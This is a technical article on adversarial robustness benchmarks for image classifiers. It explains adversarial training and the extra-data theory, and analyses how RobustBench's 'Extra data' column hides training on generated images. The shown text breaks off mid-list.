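# Separating data gains from method gains on adversarial robustness leaderboards

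## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and why more images help

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an image classifier to stay correct when someone slightly alters an image to make it fail. An ordinary neural network that recognizes well over 90% of a set of photographs can get practically all of them wrong after changes too small for most people to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples and have proposed many ways to train classifiers to withstand them. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) pointed to more than 3,000 papers on the topic and observed that it was often unclear which defenses worked. To address this, they created a public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, that tests every entry with the same attack and ranks entries by how well they withstand it.

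The entries use different training methods, but some networks are also several times larger than others, and some were trained on many more images. Any of these differences, or several together, can raise a score, so readers can't tell from the rank alone which ones did.

### The perturbation limit and the measured score

The most studied leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as frog and deer, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three color values between 0 and 255. Under the leaderboard's threat model, the attacker can change every value by up to 8 and has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value.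 The limit of 8/255 is a convention from earlier work and is small enough that the true class of a photograph should stay the same.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute that for a large network; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead search for a perturbation of each test image that makes the classifier wrong. Leaderboards report robust accuracy as the share of images still labeled correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried within the limit. This number is an upper bound on the ideal one, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist. A better search can therefore lower the score but never raise it. Certification methods give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, and RobustBench leaves them out.

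How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the network's loss responds to each color value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated scores to two weaknesses of PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of its usual loss, the cross-entropy, vanishes when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can make this gradient vanish, leaving PGD without a direction to move in.

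Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and maximizes the cross-entropy;
- the same procedure with a different loss, one that rescaling the outputs does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

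An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied this test to 49 published models without random components and got a lower score than the original paper reported in all cases but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points, and one CIFAR-10 defense fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Sound defenses also scored lower, including two that recur below: an early adversarially trained network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one trained on half a million additional images fell from 62.5% to 59.53%. Rival methods often differ by less than these drops of about three points, so scores from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same attack.

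RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack on every entry and lists a lower figure beside the result whenever someone finds a stronger attack. It also excludes some models, such as those that behave randomly or have zero gradients, because these designs tend to hinder the standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

### Adversarial training

Croce and Hein found that the most robust models in their survey all relied on some form of adversarial training. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on images $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

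$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximization is an attack on the current network. The outer minimization is training, on whatever the attack has produced.

In each training step on CIFAR-10, with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, the program draws a batch of training images and adds to each a random perturbation within the limit of 8. It then runs PGD for seven steps of size 2, holding the weights fixed and clipping the perturbation to the limit after each step. Next, it computes the loss on only the perturbed images, with their original labels, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. Because the weights have changed, the program has to run the attack afresh on the next batch. Adversarial training therefore needs about eight gradient computations per training step, where ordinary training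 needs one.

It is not obvious that this works, because the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed even though the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss under attack still fell steadily.

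Later training methods mostly change the loss, the attack or the schedule. TRADES (2019), a baseline in much later work, uses the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The penalty needs no label, so it can also be applied to unlabeled images.

Network size also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training of the same networks succeeded. Most leaderboard entries on CIFAR-10 are wide residual networks, whose names give their size. In the notation of *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), by Zagoruyko and Komodakis, WideResNet-70-16 (or WRN-70-16) has 70 convolutional layers and is 16 times as wide as the original thin design. According to *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization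 on Gradient Confusion* (2019), the layers form three groups of blocks with $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels, where $k$ is the widening factor, and the depth is four more than six times the number of blocks per group. WRN-28-10 therefore has four blocks per group and up to 640 channels, and WRN-70-16 has eleven and up to 1,024 channels.

A WideResNet's parameter count grows linearly with the number of blocks and quadratically with the width. WRN-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, according to *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018). By this scaling, WRN-70-16 has roughly seven times as many, so two entries labelled "WideResNet" may differ greatly in size.

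### Why robust training needs more images

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can make a network robust on the images it was trained on but much less robust on new ones, a problem that ordinary training mostly avoids. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network against PGD until it fitted the training images even under attack. Its accuracy on test images under attack was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. On clean test images, the same network reached about 87%.

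Schmidt and colleagues argued that the dataset might be too small, and they supported this with a model simple enough for proof. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $x$ is $y\theta^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ coordinates. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1, while $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. When $d$ is large, any single coordinate of $x$ is mostly noise, but the classes are still easy to tell apart by adding up evidence from many coordinates.

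One labeled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses $w = yx$ and labels new points by the sign of the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$. Its signal is about $d$, and its noise is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d} = c^2 d$. If $c$ is small, the signal is much larger than the noise, and the error stays below 1%.

An attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by pushing each one against the sign of $w_i$, which lowers the inner product by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values $|w_i|$. With a single example, the entries of $w$ are mostly noise of size about $\sigma$, so the damage is about $\varepsilon\sigma d$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this outgrows the signal $d$ as the dimension rises. Averaging over $n$ examples shrinks the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the damage stays below the signal once $n$ exceeds roughly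 $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. This rough calculation gives the rate that Schmidt and colleagues prove, which is on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples for robust accuracy, compared with one for ordinary accuracy.

The second half of their result applies to every learning algorithm, not just averaging. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, none does appreciably better than guessing. In the proof, the best estimate of $\theta^*$ from the examples is a vector $\bar z$, whose entries are small enough to fit within the perturbation limit when examples are few. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from the positive inputs and adds it to the negative ones, which makes the two classes look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples. In this model, a better training method therefore cannot make up for missing data.

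The Gaussian model is stylized, and its theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, so it doesn't give a number of images for CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues also showed that robustness doesn't always require extra data. If every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack, rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. A similar thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The amount of data needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of image, and sometimes on the architecture. Still, on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did,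 as one would expect from the Gaussian model.

### Where the additional images came from

Researchers have drawn on three sources for training images beyond those in CIFAR-10. The most direct is another dataset of real images with human labels. For example, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika first trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, a much larger labeled collection, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. But good labels are expensive, and few datasets match CIFAR-10 closely.

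The second source is real images without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, started from the thought that robustness mostly asks a classifier to give stable answers around each image, and that stability does not require knowing the correct answer. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is already accurate, though not robust, so it can supply the labels. Their procedure has three stages:

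1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labeled images (theirs reached 96.0% on the clean test set).
2. Let it label the new images. Its predictions are called pseudo-labels, and they stay fixed from then on.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the original and the pseudo-labeled images together.

Carmon and colleagues proved that this closes the gap in the Gaussian model. With enough unlabeled inputs, the labels that suffice for ordinary accuracy also suffice for robust accuracy, because pseudo-labels that are right more often than wrong still point the average in the correct direction. On SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra training images whose true labels are known, the benefit came almost entirely from the images rather than their true labels. Robust accuracy under a PGD attack with a limit of 4/255 was 86.0% with pseudo-labels on the extra images and 86.4% with the true labels.

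Additional images help adversarial training but do not replace it, so the third stage is still necessary. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 plus the same additional images, it scored 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack.

For CIFAR-10, the new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million pictures that its makers gathered by entering keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of that collection. Most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 to sort images into the ten classes plus "none of these". They removed every image close to a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million candidates, and kept the 50,000 images per class that the network classified with the most confidence. The resulting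 500,000 images were ten times the original training set, but many of those labeled as frogs or deer showed neither animal. Carmon and colleagues left the errors in, partly because real unlabeled data would contain such errors too. In further tests, robustness still improved noticeably when only half of the additional images were relevant.

Three other groups explored unlabeled data at about the same time. One of them, Uesato and colleagues in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), also used 80 Million Tiny Images and obtained comparable results. The set from Carmon and colleagues became the usual choice among RobustBench entries with extra data. Its parent collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, had been withdrawn by 2021 because it contained offensive images, as Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues noted in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021).

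Gowal and colleagues presented the third source, generated images, partly to avoid relying on the withdrawn collection. They trained a generative model only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, sampled new images, and gave these pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000. Adversarial training then minimized $\alpha$ times the worst-case loss on original images plus $1-\alpha$ times the worst-case loss on generated ones. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the method of Mądry and colleagues, while $\alpha = 0$ trains the robust network only on generated images.

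## What the "Extra data" column on RobustBench records

RobustBench records additional training images in a single yes-or-no column, "Extra data". An entry is normally marked "yes" if it used external data and "no" if it used only generated images, whose number appears in a footnote under the paper's title. The top CIFAR-10 entry, a WideResNet-94-16 with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, is therefore marked "no", although it was trained with 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set.

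### How an entry gets its mark

To submit a model, the submitter first runs a benchmark function from RobustBench's software package. The function measures accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, and writes both numbers to a small JSON file. Croce and colleagues' package documentation shows the finished file for one entry, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The function fills in two of the file's twelve fields, the accuracies, and the submitter types in the other ten, including the architecture, the perturbation limit and `additional_data`, which is `false` in this example. The submitter then opens a request on the project's GitHub page using the "New Model(s)" template.

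The example file has no field for the number of additional images or their source. The instructions include an example of `additional_data` but don't define it, so submitters have to decide whether images from a generative model count.

A new entry must meet the restrictions on model design, have a public paper describing the technique, and include the network's weights. Submitters who want to keep the weights private can email them to the maintainers, who list the model on the leaderboard but leave it out of the Model Zoo, the package's collection of downloadable models. Croce and colleagues also allow temporary entries without weights, which they label "unverified" and may later remove.

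These rules protect the accuracy figures well. The maintainers rerun AutoAttack themselves, and an automatic test in the package compares each downloadable model's clean accuracy with the number on file. The "Extra data" mark is harder to check because a network's weights contain no list of its training images, so anyone who doubts a mark has to read the paper.

The maintainers sometimes revise the field. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench*, a log of changes to the package, lists a change titled "additional data flags corrected". It comes right after the addition of the models from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), which use one million generated images and are marked "no" today. The title doesn't identify which models' flags changed, so the correction may be unrelated to that addition.

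### How generated images came to sit under "no"

Croce and colleagues mark extra data because it "gives a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy. The maintainers use the footnotes more broadly, to point out entries that aim at something besides the highest robust accuracy, such as a compressed network or training that takes little compute. Other footnotes record a slightly smaller perturbation limit in training or the attack that produced the lower of two scores.

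In late 2020, a reader could reasonably take a "no" in the "Extra data" column to mean that a model was trained only on the original training set. An early copy of the leaderboard's start page, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, has no entry with generated images. Nine of the top twelve CIFAR-10 entries had a "yes", including the first five. The best entry with a "no" was sixth, at 57.14% robust accuracy.

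Generated images reached the leaderboard in 2021. The first figure in the published version of the founding paper shows the top three CIFAR-10 rows of that time. The first two have a "yes". The third, a WideResNet-106-16 from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) with a robust accuracy of 64.58%, has a "no" and a footnote about one million synthetic images. Croce and colleagues chose these rows for the figure, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a submitter's mistake. However, their explanation of the mark doesn't mention generated images. They may have reasoned that a generative model can learn from the 50,000 original images alone, though it is debatable whether that justifies a "no".

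### Counts by data regime

On 2 April 2026 the CIFAR-10 table listed 98 robust models, plus one ordinary network for comparison. A day later RobustBench listed 38 robust models for CIFAR-100, a dataset of equally small photographs in 100 classes. They divide as follows:

| Mark and footnote | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 26 | 9 |
| "No", with a footnote on generated images | 22 | 10 |
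| "No", without such a footnote | 50 | 19 |
| All robust models | 98 | 38 |

The first row matches an independent count in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the clean accuracy of every robust model on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of ordinary classifiers. It reported that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models (26 of 98) and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models (9 of 38) use additional data. Adding the models in the second row raises the totals to 48 of 98 and 19 of 38. About half of the models on each leaderboard therefore used additional images of some kind, roughly twice the share marked in the column.

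The top 37 CIFAR-10 entries all used additional images. The highest-ranked entry with none on record is a WideResNet-34-20 at rank 38, with a robust accuracy of 58.09%. On CIFAR-100, the highest such entry is at rank 13, with 32.52%, compared with 42.66% for the leader.

Even the third row of the table may include some models that used images outside the original set, since a footnote appears only if somebody added one. For example, *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (2020) has a "no" on the CIFAR-10 table and no note on which images it used for pretraining. The 50 and 19 are therefore best read as upper limits.

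The 22 CIFAR-10 models in the second row also differ widely among themselves:

| Generated images | Models | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 | 64.58% |
| about 6 million | 1 | 61.55% |
| 10 million | 4 | 63.89% |
| 20 million | 2 | 67.73% |
| 50 million | 2 | 71.07% |
| 100 million | 3 | 66.10% |
| 300 million | 2 | 73.71% |

Gowal and colleagues' 2021 models, trained with 100 million generated images, score below models from 2023 and 2024 trained with 20 million, so the number of images isn't all that matters. The title of one of the later papers, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, suggests that the quality of the generative model is one reason. The footnotes give the number of generated images but not the model that produced them.

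The leaderboard gives even less detail about external data. None of the 26 CIFAR-10 entries with a "yes" has a footnote that names an outside dataset or gives its size. A reader can tell from the leaderboard whether a model used 1 million or 300 million generated images, but has to open the paper to find out how many external images it used.

### Hard cases

A "yes" also covers images used only in pretraining, where a network learns from one dataset before continuing on another. The ImageNet-pretrained network of Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika has a "yes" on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables, even though the ImageNet images affected only the starting weights of the final training stage.

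The same reading probably applies to the three entries from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), which are three sizes of an architecture called XCiT. All three have a "yes" on both CIFAR tables and no footnote. They also appear on the ImageNet leaderboard, so they were most likely trained on ImageNet first and then adapted to the smaller datasets.

This rule is hard to apply on ImageNet. The leaderboard uses the standard ImageNet training set of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, but researchers often start adversarial training from the weights of an ordinary pretrained network. For large architectures such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which both appear on the leaderboard, widely used weights were trained on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large as the standard set. A robust model that starts from such weights uses external data in the same way as the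 CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and colleagues, so consistent marking would give it a "yes".

Bunzel counted 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models as using no additional data and called this the "cleanest" of his four tracks. So at most one model on the track can have a "yes" because of its pretraining, and a "no" may mean only that nobody added images during adversarial training. The column doesn't record where each model's starting weights came from, so readers can't tell from it whether the track is as clean as its marks suggest.

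Two of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. MixedNUTS, at rank 6, and a model based on adaptive smoothing, at rank 8, each combine a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a ResNet-152 to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Both are marked "yes" in the "Extra data" column. According to their footnotes, the robust network used 50 million generated images, which would be marked "no" under the usual convention.

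The ResNet-152 is a more likely reason. A second CIFAR-100 ensemble from the adaptive smoothing paper also has a "yes", although its footnote doesn't mention generated images. If the ResNet-152 was pretrained on outside images, as is common for networks of this size, that one member could be enough to give the whole ensemble a "yes". Pretraining would also help explain why one of these ensembles classifies 85.21% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, when Bunzel's reference figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%.

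Pretraining can't explain the "yes" entries for the MeanSparse models. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts an operator into a network after adversarial training to make its internal features sparser. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank 2 model is the rank 1 model with this operator added. The rank 7 model on CIFAR-10 is the rank 4 model with the operator added. The column lists "no" for all three original networks and "yes" for all three modified versions.

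This could be a typing error, but the submitters may also have taken the question literally and counted the generated images used to train the original networks. The ImageNet leaderboard gives some support to the second explanation. The package documentation lists two MeanSparse models there, and only one of the 30 robust models has a "yes", so at least one of the two must have a "no". Adding the operator evidently isn't enough for a "yes". The CIFAR versions differ in that their base models used tens or hundreds of millions of generated images.

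RobustBench gives the first and second CIFAR-10 entries opposite marks, although both networks' weights come from the same adversarial training. Regardless of their marks, 26 CIFAR-10 models depend on generated images: the 22 with a "no", the two ensembles and the two MeanSparse models.

### Filtering on "no"

CIFAR-10 models with a "no" in the "Extra data" column may still have trained on generated images. Of the 98 robust models, 72 have a "no", and the first 19 of those used between 1 million and 300 million generated images. The 20th is the first with none on record. A researcher who has tested a new training method using only the original 50,000 images therefore can't find comparable results just by keeping the "no" rows.

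The leader of the filtered list is 15.6 percentage points above the 20th model in robust accuracy. The two also differ in training method and size (a WideResNet-94-16 versus a WideResNet-34-20), so the gap doesn't isolate the data gain. But the new method would look much weaker than the apparent leader even if it beat every model on the table trained only on the original set. The filter also removes Carmon and colleagues' network because it used 500,000 external images, while keeping two networks that used 600 times as many generated images.

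A more careful filter removes every row with a "yes" and then every row whose footnote contains the word "synthetic", which leaves the 50 models with no additional images on record. Searching for "synthetic" alone finds only 24 of the 26 models that depend on generated images. It misses the two MeanSparse models because their footnotes name only the network that was modified, so a reader also has to look up the original network's entry.

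The package's own list of downloadable models omits both the column and the footnotes. Some model names hint at the extra data. The `extra` in `Rebuffi2021Fixing_70_16_cutmix_extra` indicates external data, and the `ddpm` at the end of the corresponding name refers to a diffusion model, the kind of generative model that supplied the images. The name of the top model, `Bartoldson2024Adversarial_WRN-94-16`, does not indicate its use of 300 million generated images.

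### How later studies use the mark

These choices affect any analysis of the leaderboard's data. Bunzel described the RobustBench field as recording whether a model used data beyond the standard training set. Taken literally, that description covers generated images, but his percentages are based on how the column is marked, which leaves most of them out.

His main result doesn't depend on the mark, because he subtracted an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy from that of each of 186 robust models, whatever data either had used. The data regime matters more in a second comparison, between the ten most robust models on each leaderboard and ordinary classifiers listed as using no extra data. On CIFAR-10, those ten models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

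Bunzel ranked models by AutoAttack score, and none of the top ten relies only on the original training set. Nine depend on generated images, and the tenth is built on a network trained with external data. Additional images tend to raise clean accuracy too, so models trained without them probably lose more clean accuracy in becoming robust. The model at rank 38, the most robust one with no additional images recorded, has a clean accuracy of 86.10%, which is 13.4 points below the same ordinary classifier.

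Bunzel took the ordinary classifiers' scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results and had its own yes/no flag for additional data. He warned that this flag might miss some distinctions, such as pretraining on the same dataset without labels. It seems to have missed larger ones too. His best ImageNet classifier overall is CoCa (2022), with 91.0%, and his best classifier without extra data has the same score, which suggests that CoCa was flagged as using none. But CoCa's makers trained it on a huge collection of images and text from outside ImageNet.

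Some researchers don't follow RobustBench's convention when describing the leading CIFAR-10 results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributed the record robustness on CIFAR-10 to "data scaling" with 50 million additional images. RobustBench lists two single networks trained with 50 million generated images on CIFAR-10, and both have "no" under "Extra data".

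## Whether generated images count as extra data

The case for a "no" beside a model trained on generated images has three parts:

1. The researchers trained the generative model, and the classifier that labels its images, only on the original training set.
2. Anything computed from that set contains no information about the world that the set itself lacked.
3. A rule about training data limits what goes into training and leaves researchers free to compute whatever they like from it.

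If all three hold, a network trained with 300 million generated images still depends on only 50,000 photographs, and "no" is the right mark.

### Two conventions

Gowal and colleagues presented their work as an attempt to get more out of the original training set in the setting without external data. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) went further and classed generated images as a form of data augmentation, a term that usually means varying the training images by flipping or cropping them. They distinguished "heuristics-driven" augmentation, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, from "data-driven" augmentation, which includes generative models.

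*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) likewise calls generated images "learning-based data augmentation". Its summary table has a column for external datasets, with a cross for the paper's own models, but its detailed tables give the number of generated images for each model.

The first two of these three papers come from the same DeepMind group, so their opinions are not independent. The group released *Fixing Data Augmentation* in March 2021 and later reworked it into two conference papers, including the one by Gowal and colleagues.

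Other researchers describe the same kind of images as data. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022) used the phrase "additional data from proxy distributions" for samples from the distributions that generative models learn in place of the real one. They proposed using such images to avoid collecting more real ones, and proved a limit on how much a classifier's robustness can differ between the proxy and real distributions. Even Gowal and colleagues wrote that generative models can "artificially increase the size of the original training set", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models add no data.

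### Where the generator's own training images came from

On CIFAR-10, the generators in these papers seem to depend only on the original images. Rebuffi and colleagues used three generators. They trained BigGAN themselves and downloaded the other two already trained, including DDPM, the diffusion model that produced their best results. The makers of the downloaded generators confirmed to them that they had used only the CIFAR-10 training set. The labeling classifier was an ordinary WRN-28-10, also trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, and it labels 95.68% of the test images correctly.

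A labeling classifier trained on outside images would break the rule, but it probably wouldn't raise robust accuracy much on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues tried labeling classifiers of varying quality. With one that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 trained on a million DDPM images reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% in their main experiment. The main experiment's classifier was about 21 points more accurate, but this raised robust accuracy by less than 3 points. Labeling accuracy can improve by fewer than 5 more points.

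The generator's own training set matters much more. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images. For this dataset, Gowal and colleagues departed from their own restriction and used a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet, from which they requested only the 200 relevant classes. Wang and colleagues tested both options with a newer diffusion model called EDM. Every row below is a WRN-28-10, and every generator supplied one million images:

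| Generator | Robust accuracy on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 21.56% |
| EDM trained on TinyImageNet only | 23.40% |
| DDPM trained on ImageNet | 26.66% |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 31.30% |

The ImageNet version of EDM raised robust accuracy by 9.74 points and the TinyImageNet version by 1.84. The comparison is not exact because Wang and colleagues used a larger share of generated images with the ImageNet version, but batch size and training length were the same. Most of the larger gain must come from the ImageNet photographs that TinyImageNet leaves out.

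A generator's training photographs affect the classifier only through the generator. But RobustBench already marks the network of Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika "yes" for extra data, although ImageNet affected only its starting weights. By the same reasoning, a classifier trained on images from a generator that learned from ImageNet uses extra data, unless ImageNet is the original training set. This applies even more to text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, which are trained on collections far larger than ImageNet. RobustBench's footnotes don't name the generator, so readers can't tell from them whether a "no" is correct.

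### Choosing a generator with an ImageNet network

Outside images can also influence the result in a less direct way. Researchers usually judge a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, they pass real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the activity of one of its last layers. They then compare the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

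$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means that the Inception network extracts more similar features from the two sets of images. Gowal and colleagues kept the version of BigGAN with the lowest FID. Wang and colleagues used FID to choose their generators for CIFAR-100 and SVHN and to set the number of sampling steps, the rounds of denoising that turn random noise into an image. Because the Inception network was trained on ImageNet, ImageNet data indirectly influenced which images were used to train the classifier.

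Such a choice can add very little outside information. Picking one of $k$ options conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and Wang and colleagues compared eight step counts, so their choice conveyed at most three bits. It also had little effect on robustness between 15 and 40 steps, where robust accuracy stayed between 63.03% and 63.35%. For comparison, repeated training runs of one setting varied by about 0.12 points. Robust accuracy dropped substantially only with very short sampling, to 57.78% at five steps.

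FID isn't a reliable way to choose a generator. In the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 versus 3.15), but training on its images produced a less robust classifier (58.17% versus 60.73%).

To explain this, they made a second measurement that also used the test set. They took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and a generator, and used Inception features to find each generated image's nearest neighbor among all the others. Ideally, a third of the neighbors would come from each group. DDPM came closest to this among the generators they tried, with 29.29% of neighbors from the training set, 29.17% from the test set and 41.54% from the generated images.

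No data rule allows test images to shape training, so picking a generator with a measurement that uses them would be improper in principle. But Gowal and colleagues used the measurement to explain results, and they trained classifiers on images from every generator. Even if they had used it to choose between their four main generators, the choice would have passed only two bits of information about the test images into training.

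The concern would be much more serious if somebody used an outside network to select individual images. Rebuffi and colleagues kept the best-scoring million of five million samples. Such a selection can convey up to about 3.6 million bits, because it involves a separate decision about every image. Their selection was legitimate because the classifier that scored the images was trained only on CIFAR-10. Scoring them with a network trained on ImageNet would break the rule, even if the generator met it. Pan, Tang and colleagues also suspect, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, that large generated sets end up too close to particular test images, but that is a separate question.

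### No new information, but still a large gain

The claim that computation adds no information about the world is a theorem, known as the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ stand for the unknown distribution of real images, $S$ for the training set drawn from it, and $G$ for the generated images. The mutual information $I(W;S)$ measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. Once $S$ is fixed, $G$ depends only on the generator's random numbers, which have nothing to do with $W$, so $I(W;G \mid S) = 0$. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

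$$I(W;S,G) = I(W;S) + I(W;G \mid S) = I(W;S).$$

The training set $S$ and the generated images $G$ together contain no more information about the world $W$ than $S$ alone, so $I(W;S,G) = I(W;S)$. Expanding the left side as $I(W;G) + I(W;S \mid G)$ shows that $I(W;G)$ can't exceed $I(W;S)$ either.

Generated data can be useless in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where the classifier averages the labeled examples into an estimate $\bar z$ of the class center. Suppose someone fits a generator to the $n$ original examples. The generator estimates the class centers as $+\bar z$ and $-\bar z$ and produces new points scattered around them. Averaging a million of these points gives back $\bar z$, with the same errors as before. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, including one that starts by training a generator.

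On CIFAR-10, however, Gowal and colleagues found that a WRN-28-10 reached 58.43% when trained only on a million images generated by a DDPM, which had itself been trained on the 50,000 original images. The same network reached 54.44% when trained on the originals.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits how much information is present but not how much of it a given learner uses. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so by this measure someone who already has the number gains no information from being told the factors, but they are spared the work of factoring. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 generalizes so poorly that another procedure has a lot of room to extract more from the same photographs.

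A generator can also help through the assumptions built into it. Suppose that in the Gaussian model the coordinates of the true center $\theta^*$ come in runs of 100 equal values, a crude version of how neighboring pixels tend to be similar. A generator designed around this pattern can average within each run, which reduces the noise in its estimate tenfold, as if it had 100 times as many examples. A plain averaging classifier trained on enough of the generator's samples ends up with this better estimate, although the pattern isn't built into the classifier. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues doesn't rule this out because their proof assumes no such pattern in $\theta^*$.

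Real diffusion models have assumptions of this sort in their network design and the way they learn to remove noise. People developed these assumptions over many years of working with photographs, including those in CIFAR-10, so the assumptions are, strictly speaking, a second way for knowledge of the world to reach the classifier. The same is true of the convolutional layers in every WideResNet, and no leaderboard counts those as data.

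If the gain comes from better assumptions, a better generator should help even when its training data is unchanged, and it does. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.73% with a WRN-28-10 and a million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% with a million EDM images, using the same batch size and number of epochs and almost the same training procedure. Both generators were trained on the same 50,000 photographs. The EDM result is also slightly higher than the 63.05% that Rebuffi and colleagues got with 500,000 real images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

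The theorem is correct, but it shows only that the gain comes from better use of the original images. It gives no reason to expect the gain to be small, or to treat models with and without it as comparable.

### One million blurry images

Diffusion models are complicated enough that it's hard to say what their images contribute. Gowal and colleagues therefore also tried about the simplest generator possible:

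1. Take the 5,000 training images of one class and use principal component analysis to reduce each image's 3,072 color values to 200 coordinates.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of these coordinates.
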